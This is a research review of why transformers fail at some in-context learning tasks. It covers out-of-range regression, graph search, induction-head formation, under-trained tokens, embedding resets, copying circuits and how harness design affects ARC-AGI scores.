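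They then drew the coefficients from wider ranges. The table gives the average squared error for straight lines. In the column for range 5, for example, the coefficients lay between −5 and 5. Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 at range 10.

| Model | Range 1 | Range 3 | Range 5 | Range 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | <0.001 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| No final normalisation | <0.001 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 36.0 |
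| Attention layers only | <0.001 | 0.83 | 6.26 | 39.2 |
| Linear attention | <0.001 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.7 |
| Softer attention | <0.001 | 0.83 | 4.81 | 30.4 |
| No attention or normalisation | <0.001 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.9 |
| Standard, trained on range 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| Standard, trained on range 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Transformer with built-in regression | <0.001 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

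Least squares would give the exact answer for any range of coefficients, but the standard transformer's error rose steeply when the coefficients were outside the training range. Naim and colleagues found the same pattern for polynomials of every degree from one to six and attribute it to two parts of the architecture.

One architectural limit comes from the final normalisation. Before producing its output, a standard transformer subtracts the mean from the final vector of *d* numbers and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting vector has length at most √*d*, however large the original was. A learned scale and shift follow, but these are fixed after training. The output of any trained model is therefore bounded, and its predictions level off as the inputs grow. A non-constant polynomial is unbounded, so no model of this kind can match one on all inputs.

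This is strictly an architectural limit, but it applies only to an unlimited range of values and does not explain why the model failed at range 3. Naim and colleagues used vectors of 256 numbers, so with a scale of one the normalised vector could have a length of 16, and the weights that turn it into a prediction have no fixed limit. A model they trained without final normalisation failed in almost the same way. Raising the scale and retraining did not help either.

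The other suspect is attention. If *a*ⱼ is the share of attention that position *j* receives, the effective number of positions that a head uses is

1 / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ²

The effective number of positions a head attends to is 40 if it divides its attention equally over 40 positions, and 1 if it attends to only one. As the point in the question moved further outside the training range, the average for the first layer fell, reaching about 1.8 at nine times the range. Naim and colleagues argue that a model cannot adapt to the examples if it uses so few of them.

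But this measurement concerns a shift in the question's input, while the errors in the table come from a shift in the coefficients. Softening the attention to spread it out also failed to restore accuracy, whether it was done after training or from the start of training. A model with linear attention, which lacks the exponential, did about as badly as the standard one.

The most informative comparison is with the network without attention or normalisation, which is not a transformer. One small feed-forward network summarises each example, and a second makes a prediction from the average of the summaries. This model failed even more badly outside the training range, so neither final normalisation nor concentrated attention can be necessary for the failure. All the models that failed had learned from a narrow range of numbers and had no regression method built in.

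Widening the training range to 5 cut the error at that range to 0.03, from 4.29 for the original model. The model trained on range 10 had an error of 0.13 at range 1, where the original was almost exact. Training on range 100 gave errors above 2,000 at every range tested. Naim and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the much larger targets and do not count them as evidence of an architectural limit. They also tested longer training, but plotted only the error within the training range, which levelled off. The test therefore cannot show how longer training affects the error outside that range.

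The model in the last row of the table uses a transformer to compute features from the inputs and a standard formula, ridge regression, to fit them to the answers. Multiplying all the answers in the prompt by ten multiplies this model's prediction by ten, so its squared error should grow 100-fold between range 1 and range 10. The measured error grew by about that much, from 0.0007 to 0.08. Changing the architecture can therefore remove the failure if the designer already knows which rule the model should apply. Wider training data can also remove most of the failure for any limited range.

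### Searching a graph given in the prompt

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) makes the clearest claim that making the model larger does not help. Each prompt listed a graph's links in random order, followed by a starting point and a goal, and the model had to name the next point on a route to the goal. Because a program generated the problems, the supply of training data was practically unlimited.

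The data determined whether a model learned to search. When the program joined points at random, most problems required looking only one or two steps ahead. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these problems did poorly on problems that required looking five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues then wrote a program that produced problems of every difficulty equally often and made shortcuts useless. The same kind of model, trained on the same number of the new problems, solved nearly all the problems in every test set.

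They also worked out how the successful models did it. For each point, the model keeps a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next, as in the constructions behind the depth bounds. When training covered searches of at most 12 steps, the model could solve searches of 13 and 14 steps but none longer. That training had not pushed the model to merge the largest sets available at each layer.

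To test scaling, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on larger and larger graphs, with 14 runs for each graph size and 236 million problems per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero. They then fixed the graphs at a maximum of 31 points and varied the size of the model. Larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to find the good one. They conclude that increasing scale alone will not produce robust search.

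This conclusion goes further than the experiments. The test of model size used one maximum graph size, so it does not show whether a large model can learn graphs that a small one cannot. The number of training problems also mattered, since the six-layer model learned graphs of up to 41 points from 883 million problems, almost four times as many as each run in the scaling test received. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might acquire the ability, or that a curriculum, which orders training problems from easy to hard, might help.

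Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. A model with only three layers learned to search one step at a time on every graph size tested. Larger models learned this version from fewer examples but needed more computation overall.

### When induction heads form

Copying from a prompt depends on induction heads, so the conditions under which they form bear directly on the dispute. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of the GPT-2 type, with 50 to 350 million parameters, on a billion tokens of ordinary web text, and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters to the analysis. They found that the heads form after about

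*N* = e^13.26 · *B*^0.63 · *C*^0.38

training tokens, where *B* is the number of texts the model processes in each step and *C* is the length of each text in tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Model size was the only one of the factors they tried that made no significant difference.

For Pythia, which processes 1,024 texts of about 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives roughly 820 million tokens, or step 390. Aoyama and colleagues also found that accuracy on repeated sequences rises slightly after the heads appear. Both results fit the jump in copying that Niu and colleagues saw between steps 512 and 1,000. If the timing doesn't depend on model size, it is less surprising that other features of copying are much the same across the Pythia sizes.

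Whether the heads form at all depends on repetition in the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of positions that complete a pattern A B … A. Reliability is the probability that B then follows again. The heads formed when reliability exceeded about

0.156 · frequency^−0.378

For heads to form, B must follow about 37% of the time if 10% of positions complete such a pattern, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. Near this boundary, a skewed distribution of words helped. In one borderline setting, heads formed only when words had the frequency distribution of natural language and also fell into groups that behaved alike.

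### From toy models to language models

The thresholds of 64 tables, 10,000 items and 120° are specific to the tasks and small networks studied. They do not apply to models trained on web-sized collections of text, where nobody knows how to count the "tasks".

Some mechanisms may not carry over to language models either. The ceiling on outputs matters when a model must produce a large number, but a language model only has to give the right token a higher logit than the others, which it can do even if its logits are bounded. The loss of in-context learning in Park and colleagues' models depended on a fixed set of tables that the models could eventually memorise. A language model cannot recall the continuation of a random string, and Pythia still copied plain sequences almost perfectly at the end of training. Recall could weaken copying indirectly, though, if memorised phrases let a model predict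 ordinary text without using earlier text.

The experiments also do not test the weakness at the centre of the dispute. None trained models on tokens whose frequencies differed a thousandfold and then compared how well the models copied the rare and common ones. Aoyama and colleagues came closest, but measured only whether induction heads appear.

Experiments on language models more directly support the influence of varied training data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3, which had already trained on an enormous amount of text, to fit functions. It still could not learn new combinations from its prompt until the fine-tuning data included a few. They then trained two LLaMA-2 models to call software tools, one only on requests that need a single tool and the other also on requests that combine several. On requests for several tools, the first got 24.1% right and the second 29.0%. Adding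 16 worked examples of combined calls to the prompt raised these scores by 2.2 and 3.0 points, so the varied training data helped more than the examples did and made the examples slightly more useful.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 design from scratch on English and German text. Fine-tuning on sentences that mixed the two languages raised the score for translating new mixed sentences into English from 33.3 to 35.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With examples in the prompt, the scores were 34.7 and 37.7. For plain German-to-English translation, however, the model trained on exactly that task scored higher, with 25.9 against 23.1.

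## Interventions on language models

Researchers can also change one thing about a language model's weights or training and see whether a weakness goes away. If the weakness disappears while the architecture stays the same, the cause was a training constraint. If it remains, the result is less conclusive, because another change might have worked. The rarest tokens are a good place to start, since a vocabulary often contains tokens that received little training.

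### Tokens with almost no training

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary almost never occur in its training data, often because the tokenizer was built from different text. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens if they make the model behave erratically. In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins reported that otherwise capable models gave bizarre answers when asked only to repeat such a token. Repeating a token doesn't require knowing its meaning, so this is an extreme case of the copying weakness.

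Under-trained tokens have distinctive vectors. Unlike the input embedding, a token's output vector *u*, from which the model computes the token's score, changes at every position in the training text. Training subtracts a small multiple of

(*p* − *y*) · *h*

from *u*, where *h* is the model's final vector at that position, *p* is the probability the model gave the token, and *y* is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never comes next, *y* is always 0, so training only ever pushes *u* away from *h*. All such tokens receive nearly the same pushes, and their output vectors become alike.

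Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this kind of likeness to detect under-trained tokens. The method starts from entries that certainly never occurred in training and averages their vectors into a reference *r*. It then ranks the other tokens by cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *r*) / (|*u*| |*r*|)

The tokens closest to the reference are probably under-trained. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applies the software to three coding models. In StarCoder2 3B, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them, which suggests that the tokenizer had fitted a few large code repositories too closely. In CodeGemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B, most of the under-trained tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

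Later methods look for other signs. GlitchHunter links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph and searches it for dense clusters. Its developers tested it on seven models and 182,517 tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, so it needs no assumption about the embeddings. GlitchProber uses unusual attention patterns and activity in the middle layers, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025).

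Changing the tokenizer can prevent much of the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two models of the Llama 3.2 1B design whose tokenizers came from the same text and shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One tokenizer filled the last 10% with more word fragments, and the other filled it with sequences of several words. The second model had far fewer tokens close to the never-trained reference. This comparison did not include a copying test, but it shows that the number of badly trained tokens depends on a choice developers make before training starts. (For a finished model, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that leaves the weights frozen and changes how the affected text splits into tokens.)

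The highest-index bands in Niu and colleagues' copying test may contain some under-trained tokens. Failures on those tokens would be poor evidence about in-context learning, since a developer could remove them from the vocabulary with little loss.

### Resetting the embeddings

Training a model differently can enable it to handle tokens it has never seen. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) call this ability structural in-context learning. They test for it by replacing a token's embedding with a random vector. If the model still does the task, it must be relying on the structure of the prompt. People do the same when they infer that the invented word "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug".

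They found that models have the ability early in training and then lose it. One of their tests was a syllogism:

> All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are

The right answer is Z, and the score compares its probability with that of Y, so guessing gives 50%. With ordinary letters in all three places, Pythia 1.4B became almost perfect over training. When an unseen token replaced X, the model's score rose sharply early in training and then fell below chance.

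A score below chance means the model preferred Y. A simple induction head would make the same choice, because Y followed "all X are" in the first premise. The model may have recognised the unseen token and copied instead of reasoning. Whatever the cause, longer training made the model worse at this task, which agrees with Niu and colleagues' view that more of the same training will not help.

Anand and colleagues studied why a small model lost its ability to classify unseen tokens as nouns or adjectives. The model could use a token's position in the sentence, or it could memorise each token's class in its embedding. After ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from the random vectors that new tokens start with. The model lost the ability just as the classes became readable from the embeddings. Memorisation had replaced a general rule, much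 as it did in Park and colleagues' Markov-chain models.

The remedy, which Chen and colleagues had introduced to help models take on new languages, is to keep erasing what the embeddings have memorised:

1. Train the model normally for a fixed number of steps, here 1,000. The embeddings begin to store facts about each token.
2. Replace every embedding with a fresh random vector and leave all the other weights alone.
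3. Continue training. Any computation that read stored facts from the embeddings now fails, while a computation that uses the structure of the prompt still works. Gradient descent strengthens the second kind because it reduces the error.
4. Repeat. The rest of the network keeps meeting random embeddings, so an unseen token no longer looks unusual to it.

With resets throughout training, the small models became nearly perfect on unseen tokens, however uneven the distribution of training tokens. Without resets, their accuracy on unseen tokens peaked early and then collapsed. On very uneven data, accuracy on the rarest tenth of the training tokens was also near zero without resets and nearly perfect with them. Making the penalty on large weights ten times as strong had little or no effect.

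Permanent resets prevent the model from ever storing anything useful in its embeddings, so Anand and colleagues stopped the resets partway through training. The models then memorised common tokens and kept the general rule for rare ones.

Researchers adapted the method to a real language model, GPT-2 large, by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps. At each step they replaced the embeddings of about 10% of the tokens with random vectors, then restored the originals afterwards. The model's score on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its score with familiar letters changed little, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of text left the score for unseen tokens well below chance.

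A short training run with a different recipe nearly removed GPT-2's weakness on this task without changing its layers or number of parameters. This is direct evidence that architecture alone does not determine how much a model depends on familiar tokens.

The same method is less certain to close the gap in copying. In the syllogism, the unseen token appeared only in the prompt and the answer was a familiar letter. Copying also requires the model to give the rare token the highest score, which depends on the token's output vector. Anand and colleagues' small fill-in-the-blank models produced unseen tokens as answers, but they used one set of vectors for both input and output, whereas Pythia has separate sets. The copying gap also narrowed during Pythia's training, while the syllogism score for unseen tokens fell, so the two weaknesses may have different causes. Anand and colleagues leave open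 whether resets would work in large-scale pretraining.

### Which gaps fine-tuning closes

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, used fine-tuning to separate two kinds of failure. They gave models a string of letters and digits, followed by a query token from that string, and asked for the token to its left or right. In "k 7 m 2 r 9" with the query "2", the left answer is "m" and the right answer is "r".

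An induction head finds the token to the right of the query's earlier occurrence. Finding the token to the left requires what Veitsman and colleagues call an anti-induction head, which attends to that earlier occurrence and copies the record of the previous token that an earlier layer left there. Both circuits have two steps and are equally simple, and the theory based on C-RASP programs treats the two directions alike.

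Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, using five worked examples and strings of 10 to 50 tokens. Every model did better to the right than to the left, at every length and with every prompt wording. The gap also appeared when the prompt contained only examples, so words such as "left" did not cause it. Larger models and models tuned to follow instructions did better to the left than smaller or untuned ones, but a clear gap remained.

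They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on each task separately. The training strings had at most 100 tokens and the test strings had 101 to 200.

| Task | Llama and Qwen, prompted, up to 50 tokens | GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a token that occurs once | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Neighbour of a repeated token's first occurrence | Poor | Perfect |
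| Neighbour of a repeated token's last occurrence | Poor | Below perfect |
| Copying a string without repeats | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copying a string with repeats | Near-perfect forwards, worse backwards | Below perfect |

Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between left and right. It also taught the model to find the neighbour of a first occurrence, which much larger models had done poorly from in-context examples. Both weaknesses therefore came from training. The tasks on which accuracy stayed below perfect are exactly those with no C-RASP program. GPT-2 reached zero training loss on these tasks with strings of up to 100 tokens, but its method did not extend reliably to longer strings.

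As expected, training on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the anti-induction heads in the fine-tuned model, its accuracy on backward copying fell to zero, while forward copying was unaffected. Pretraining on ordinary text probably leaves the anti-induction heads weak, because continuing a phrase forwards is far more useful there than reversing it.

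Veitsman and colleagues measured the gap by prompting Llama and Qwen but fine-tuned only GPT-2, so they did not show that it closes in the larger models. Training on 45,000 to 100,000 examples of a task can show that an architecture is able to learn it, but does not show that ordinary pretraining would teach it.

Whether a transformer generalises can depend on how it is trained, even when theory predicts success. Veitsman and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch with rotary position encodings like Pythia's. Models trained directly on copying strings without repeats did not generalise perfectly to longer strings. Models that learned to retrieve a single neighbour did, and applying such a model repeatedly copies the whole string. Weights that copy at every length therefore exist, but training directly on copying did not find them.

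To study the remaining limit, Veitsman and colleagues asked the Llama and Qwen models to copy shuffled "lorem ipsum" paragraphs of about 500 tokens, which repeat the same pseudo-Latin words in different orders. Each paragraph had only about 70 different tokens, and nearly half of these were followed by different tokens at different points in the text. Almost every error began at one of these ambiguous tokens. In one case, the original had "magnam" at the end of a sentence, but the model continued with "velit" because "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier.

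The models copied 500-token passages from new research papers without a mistake, even though ordinary prose also repeats tokens, so meaningful text evidently helps. Veitsman and colleagues recorded where the errors began, not how many paragraphs contained one. They also did not check which lengths appeared in the pretraining data. The errors resemble those the theory predicts, but they do not show that 500 tokens exceeds an architectural limit.

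### One copying mechanism for common and rare words

A model might copy common and rare words in different ways, for example with a general rule for common words and a less reliable method for rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by extracting circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's parts that are enough to do a task.

An automatic procedure compares two prompts. The first contains a repeated pattern, and the second has random words in place of the repetition, so there is nothing to copy. For each connection between two parts of the model, the procedure substitutes the signal from the second prompt and deletes the connection if the model's prediction hardly changes. The remaining connections form a circuit. The procedure ran three times on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with each of five word sets (four frequency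 bands and a mixture of all four), which produced 75 circuits.

Most of the difference between circuits from different frequency bands came from the procedure, which picks somewhat different connections on every run. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from different bands shared only 36.6% of their combined connections, and two circuits from the same band shared 38.5%.

The functional tests found little difference. Connections that appeared for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections common to at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. (The connections common to all five did much worse, recovering only 14% in the largest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the models have several interchangeable routes, of which the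 procedure keeps a different selection each time.)

They also replaced the model's internal vector at the last position of one prompt with the vector from a second prompt. In the same four models, the answer followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts used words from the same band. As a check on the method, they trained small transformers on a task with two separate mechanisms, one for copying and one for recall, and found that the circuits did not transfer.

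This is evidence against the idea that rare words lack a copying rule. If the same mechanism copies both rare and common words, the gap probably arises because it receives or produces a weaker signal for rare words. Two other results fit this explanation. In all five models, the prediction settled later for rare words than for common ones. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it settled about seven of 24 layers later, and Bayat Makou and colleagues could not identify the cause. Performance on rare words also fell more when connections were missing. In the same model, circuits from the two rarer frequency bands scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rarer words.

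When Bayat Makou and colleagues put two worked examples of copying before the test, accuracy rose and the gap between bands shrank in the three largest models. Part of the gap therefore comes from an unclear prompt rather than an inability to copy.

Their test has limited power, however. It had an 80% chance of detecting a band-specific advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the accuracy gap between the rarest and most common bands was at most 4 points. The test could therefore have missed a separate mechanism that added a point or two of accuracy.

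They did find an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, but it was no longer significant when they disabled connections in other ways. Those other methods damaged the larger models so badly that the comparison is weak. The main analysis leaves out the rarest words, and the larger models copied nearly all the others correctly, so the analysis describes how copying works when it succeeds and provides little evidence about the tokens on which it fails.

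### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Models trained on ordinary text learn a second way to copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models of about seven or eight billion parameters, including Pythia 6.9B. They distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. When a model is about to copy a word such as "windowpane", which may take three tokens, a token head attends to the first token and a concept head attends to the last, where information about the whole word tends to collect.

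To find token heads and concept heads, the researchers took the output of one attention head during a prompt with a repeated sequence and inserted it into a run on a prompt without the repetition. A head that made the next random token more likely counted as a token head. A head that made the second token of an upcoming multi-token name more likely, one step early, counted as a concept head. Few heads were in both groups.

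They then disabled the strongest heads of each kind by replacing their output with its average. In Llama 2 7B, the loss of the token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense sequences but left translation and the copying of English words intact. The loss of the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms and left word-for-word copying alone. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. (The results for Pythia were less clear-cut.)

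This affects how well a copying test on random tokens predicts copying in ordinary use. Only the token heads can copy nonsense sequences, but either route can copy a familiar word. A rare token may therefore be easier to copy inside a meaningful phrase than in Niu and colleagues' test, while an identifier or a password may be just as hard. The two routes might also help explain why Pythia copied whole English words better than tokens from any band of index numbers. However, most of Feucht and colleagues' tests used words of several tokens, and the separation between the routes was weaker for single-token words.

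### A working circuit with a weak signal

A model can have the machinery for a task and still fail because its prompt does not activate that machinery strongly enough. Wessel (2026) tested this in an ICML workshop paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, using two simple rules. Each example contains three arbitrary tokens, and the third repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The model sees some examples and must complete a new one.

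Yang and colleagues had earlier found three groups of attention heads that do this in sequence. The first group converts tokens into variables such as A and B. The second finds the pattern in the variables, and the third converts the predicted variable back into a token.

Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Most of the leading heads were the same in both cases, but they affected the answer up to eight times as much with ten examples. Wessel recorded the activity of these heads during a ten-example prompt and inserted it into a one-example prompt, which raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

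The intervention also worked on prompts with no examples. Inserting the activity of 16 of the model's 208 heads raised the share of ABA answers from 1% to 56%. The model completed the same prompt with A or B depending on which rule the inserted activity came from. A prompt without examples doesn't indicate the rule, so the model's original 1% was not a mistake. The experiment shows that the later parts of the circuit work even when the prompt contains no evidence of the rule.

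Wessel then tested whether the signal depends on particular tokens by taking the second group's activity from prompts with entirely different tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked about as well as activity from a prompt with matching tokens (83% for both on ABA, and 81% against 83% on ABB). In Gemma it achieved about 69% of the matched effect on ABA, and in Qwen 3 4B about half. The heads therefore carried a largely general rule, with a token-specific part in two of the three models. This resembles Niu and colleagues' account of a general ability that still depends on tokens, although the size of the dependence varied greatly between models.

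The model failed after one example, but the same weights gave the right answer when the signal was stronger, so they were able to express it. Wessel did not change the training, so the experiment cannot show whether different training would make one example enough. The task is also close to copying, and more complex kinds of reasoning may work differently.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, seems to adjust such signals rather than build new circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the circuit that models with three to four billion parameters use to choose between two classes based on labelled examples. Post-training left this circuit in place but changed how strongly its parts acted. A similar change might explain why Llama 3.1 8B became much worse at copying with gaps after Meta tuned it to follow instructions, though nobody has tested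 this.

### Adding a part that copies

Developers can also change the architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary transformers of the same size. On sequences of 128 tokens, they also had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models, because the new component did much of the copying.

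An improvement of this kind shows that the architecture affects how well a model learns to copy under a given training recipe. It does not show that the ordinary transformer had reached its limit, since a different recipe might have produced the same gain. To tell whether the architecture or the training was the limit, one would have to train both designs on data where the rare tokens appear more often and compare how well each copies them.

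## Tests of larger and newer models

The companies that build the strongest models change many things between releases, unlike researchers who intervene on a single model. A better score can therefore show that a newer model no longer has an in-context limit without showing which change removed it.

Scale had already helped with some limits by 2023. That year Wei and colleagues gave models examples with the labels reversed, such as praise marked "negative" and complaints marked "positive". Small models kept labelling new texts by their usual meaning, while the largest ones used the reversed labels. This test is similar to Niu and colleagues' counterfactual task. More recent tests use rules that no model could have learned in training.

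### Abstract puzzles from a few examples

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The change differs from puzzle to puzzle, so a model has to infer it from the prompt. The puzzles are not hard for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition built around the benchmark, describes a study in which between two and ten untrained people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it.

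OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored under 3% on the benchmark when it came out in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. In June, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, listed o3 at 6.5% on its high setting and Claude Opus 4 at 8.6%. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answer without long reasoning, solved none of the tasks.

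ARC Prize reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, and a system that refined the answers of Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%. Its *Results* page shows Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. The strongest models had scored near 3% earlier in 2025, and whatever limited them was gone 18 months later.

Results on the same page suggest that size was not the main reason. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose name implies 27 billion parameters, scored 42.4% in August 2026, higher than the best commercial model's score eight months earlier. Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 36.5% in July, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% in November.

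An ARC-AGI score measures in-context learning only if the model's weights stay fixed during the test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learns the rules by updating its weights. It trains from scratch at test time on the puzzles, including the example pairs of those it has to solve. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it scored 44% on the older ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about as well as the leading language models of mid-2025.

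The agents in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, come closer to pure in-context learning. They run on an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder pruned and compressed to run offline on four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model write and test small programs that might transform the grids correctly, and another copy checks and revises their candidate answers. The system scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry a year earlier scored 24% on the private set, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

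### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, puts a model into a small turn-based game without giving it the rules or the goal. The model has to try actions, see what happens and work out what counts as winning. At each step it receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

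The score depends on how many actions the model needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. The highest-scoring frontier model at launch was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50% (Buntz, 2026).

The result also depends on the harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called, including what goes into each prompt. ARC Prize now reports results for two kinds of harness, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page defines. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long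 conversations instead of cutting them off.

The table shows scores in per cent for five releases from 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 column uses the standard harness throughout.

| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0 | 62.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8 | 79 |
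| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8 | 70.3 |

The 79% figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The 70.3% figure comes from ARC Prize, quoted in another Mowshowitz post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the harness, but the score is so far above 79% that the model presumably used the adapter too.

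Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates the progress. News reports in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, scores still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, a very large gain.

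GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly always infer a rule when the prompt supplied the examples, but it did very badly when it had to collect the evidence itself over many moves. Several smaller models still show the same split. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%. Much of the reason for the low ARC-AGI-3 scores may be the harness rather than the size of the models, since Frieder's agents, built on a compressed open model and running on a single graphics card, scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

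### The same weights with different harnesses

OpenAI tested that possibility directly in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that hindered the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so each turn the model had to interpret the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 screens of the game.

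OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Zeng and colleagues got a much higher score from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using a harness called Schema. The model writes each game's mechanism as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. It scored 95.35% on the public games. Schema used the model's highest reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat. The same weights therefore scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games within a month.

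In the terms used for Pythia's copying, the weights could already do most of these tasks. The first score was low because the prompt lacked information, and treating it as a ceiling on in-context learning would have put that ceiling about 80 points too low. Schema's score does not measure the transformer alone either, because a computer runs the programs that the model writes, so some of the sequential work happens outside the network. The adapter has no such help, which makes the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* easier to interpret.

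| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The amount of reasoning changed the score by a factor of more than three with the standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. The adapter raised the score by 61 points even with no reasoning, which is odd because a model that does no hidden reasoning should have none to preserve. That gain presumably comes from how the adapter handles the history of the game. With the standard harness, low effort also scored worse than no reasoning, which nobody has explained.

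Astra's notes give some idea of what it learns during a game. It recorded the layout and rules in a shorthand it made up as it played, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This turns a long, repetitive prompt into a short one that keeps the relevant facts close together and leaves out the distractors. Pythia had to find a pattern among the distractors in a single pass. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

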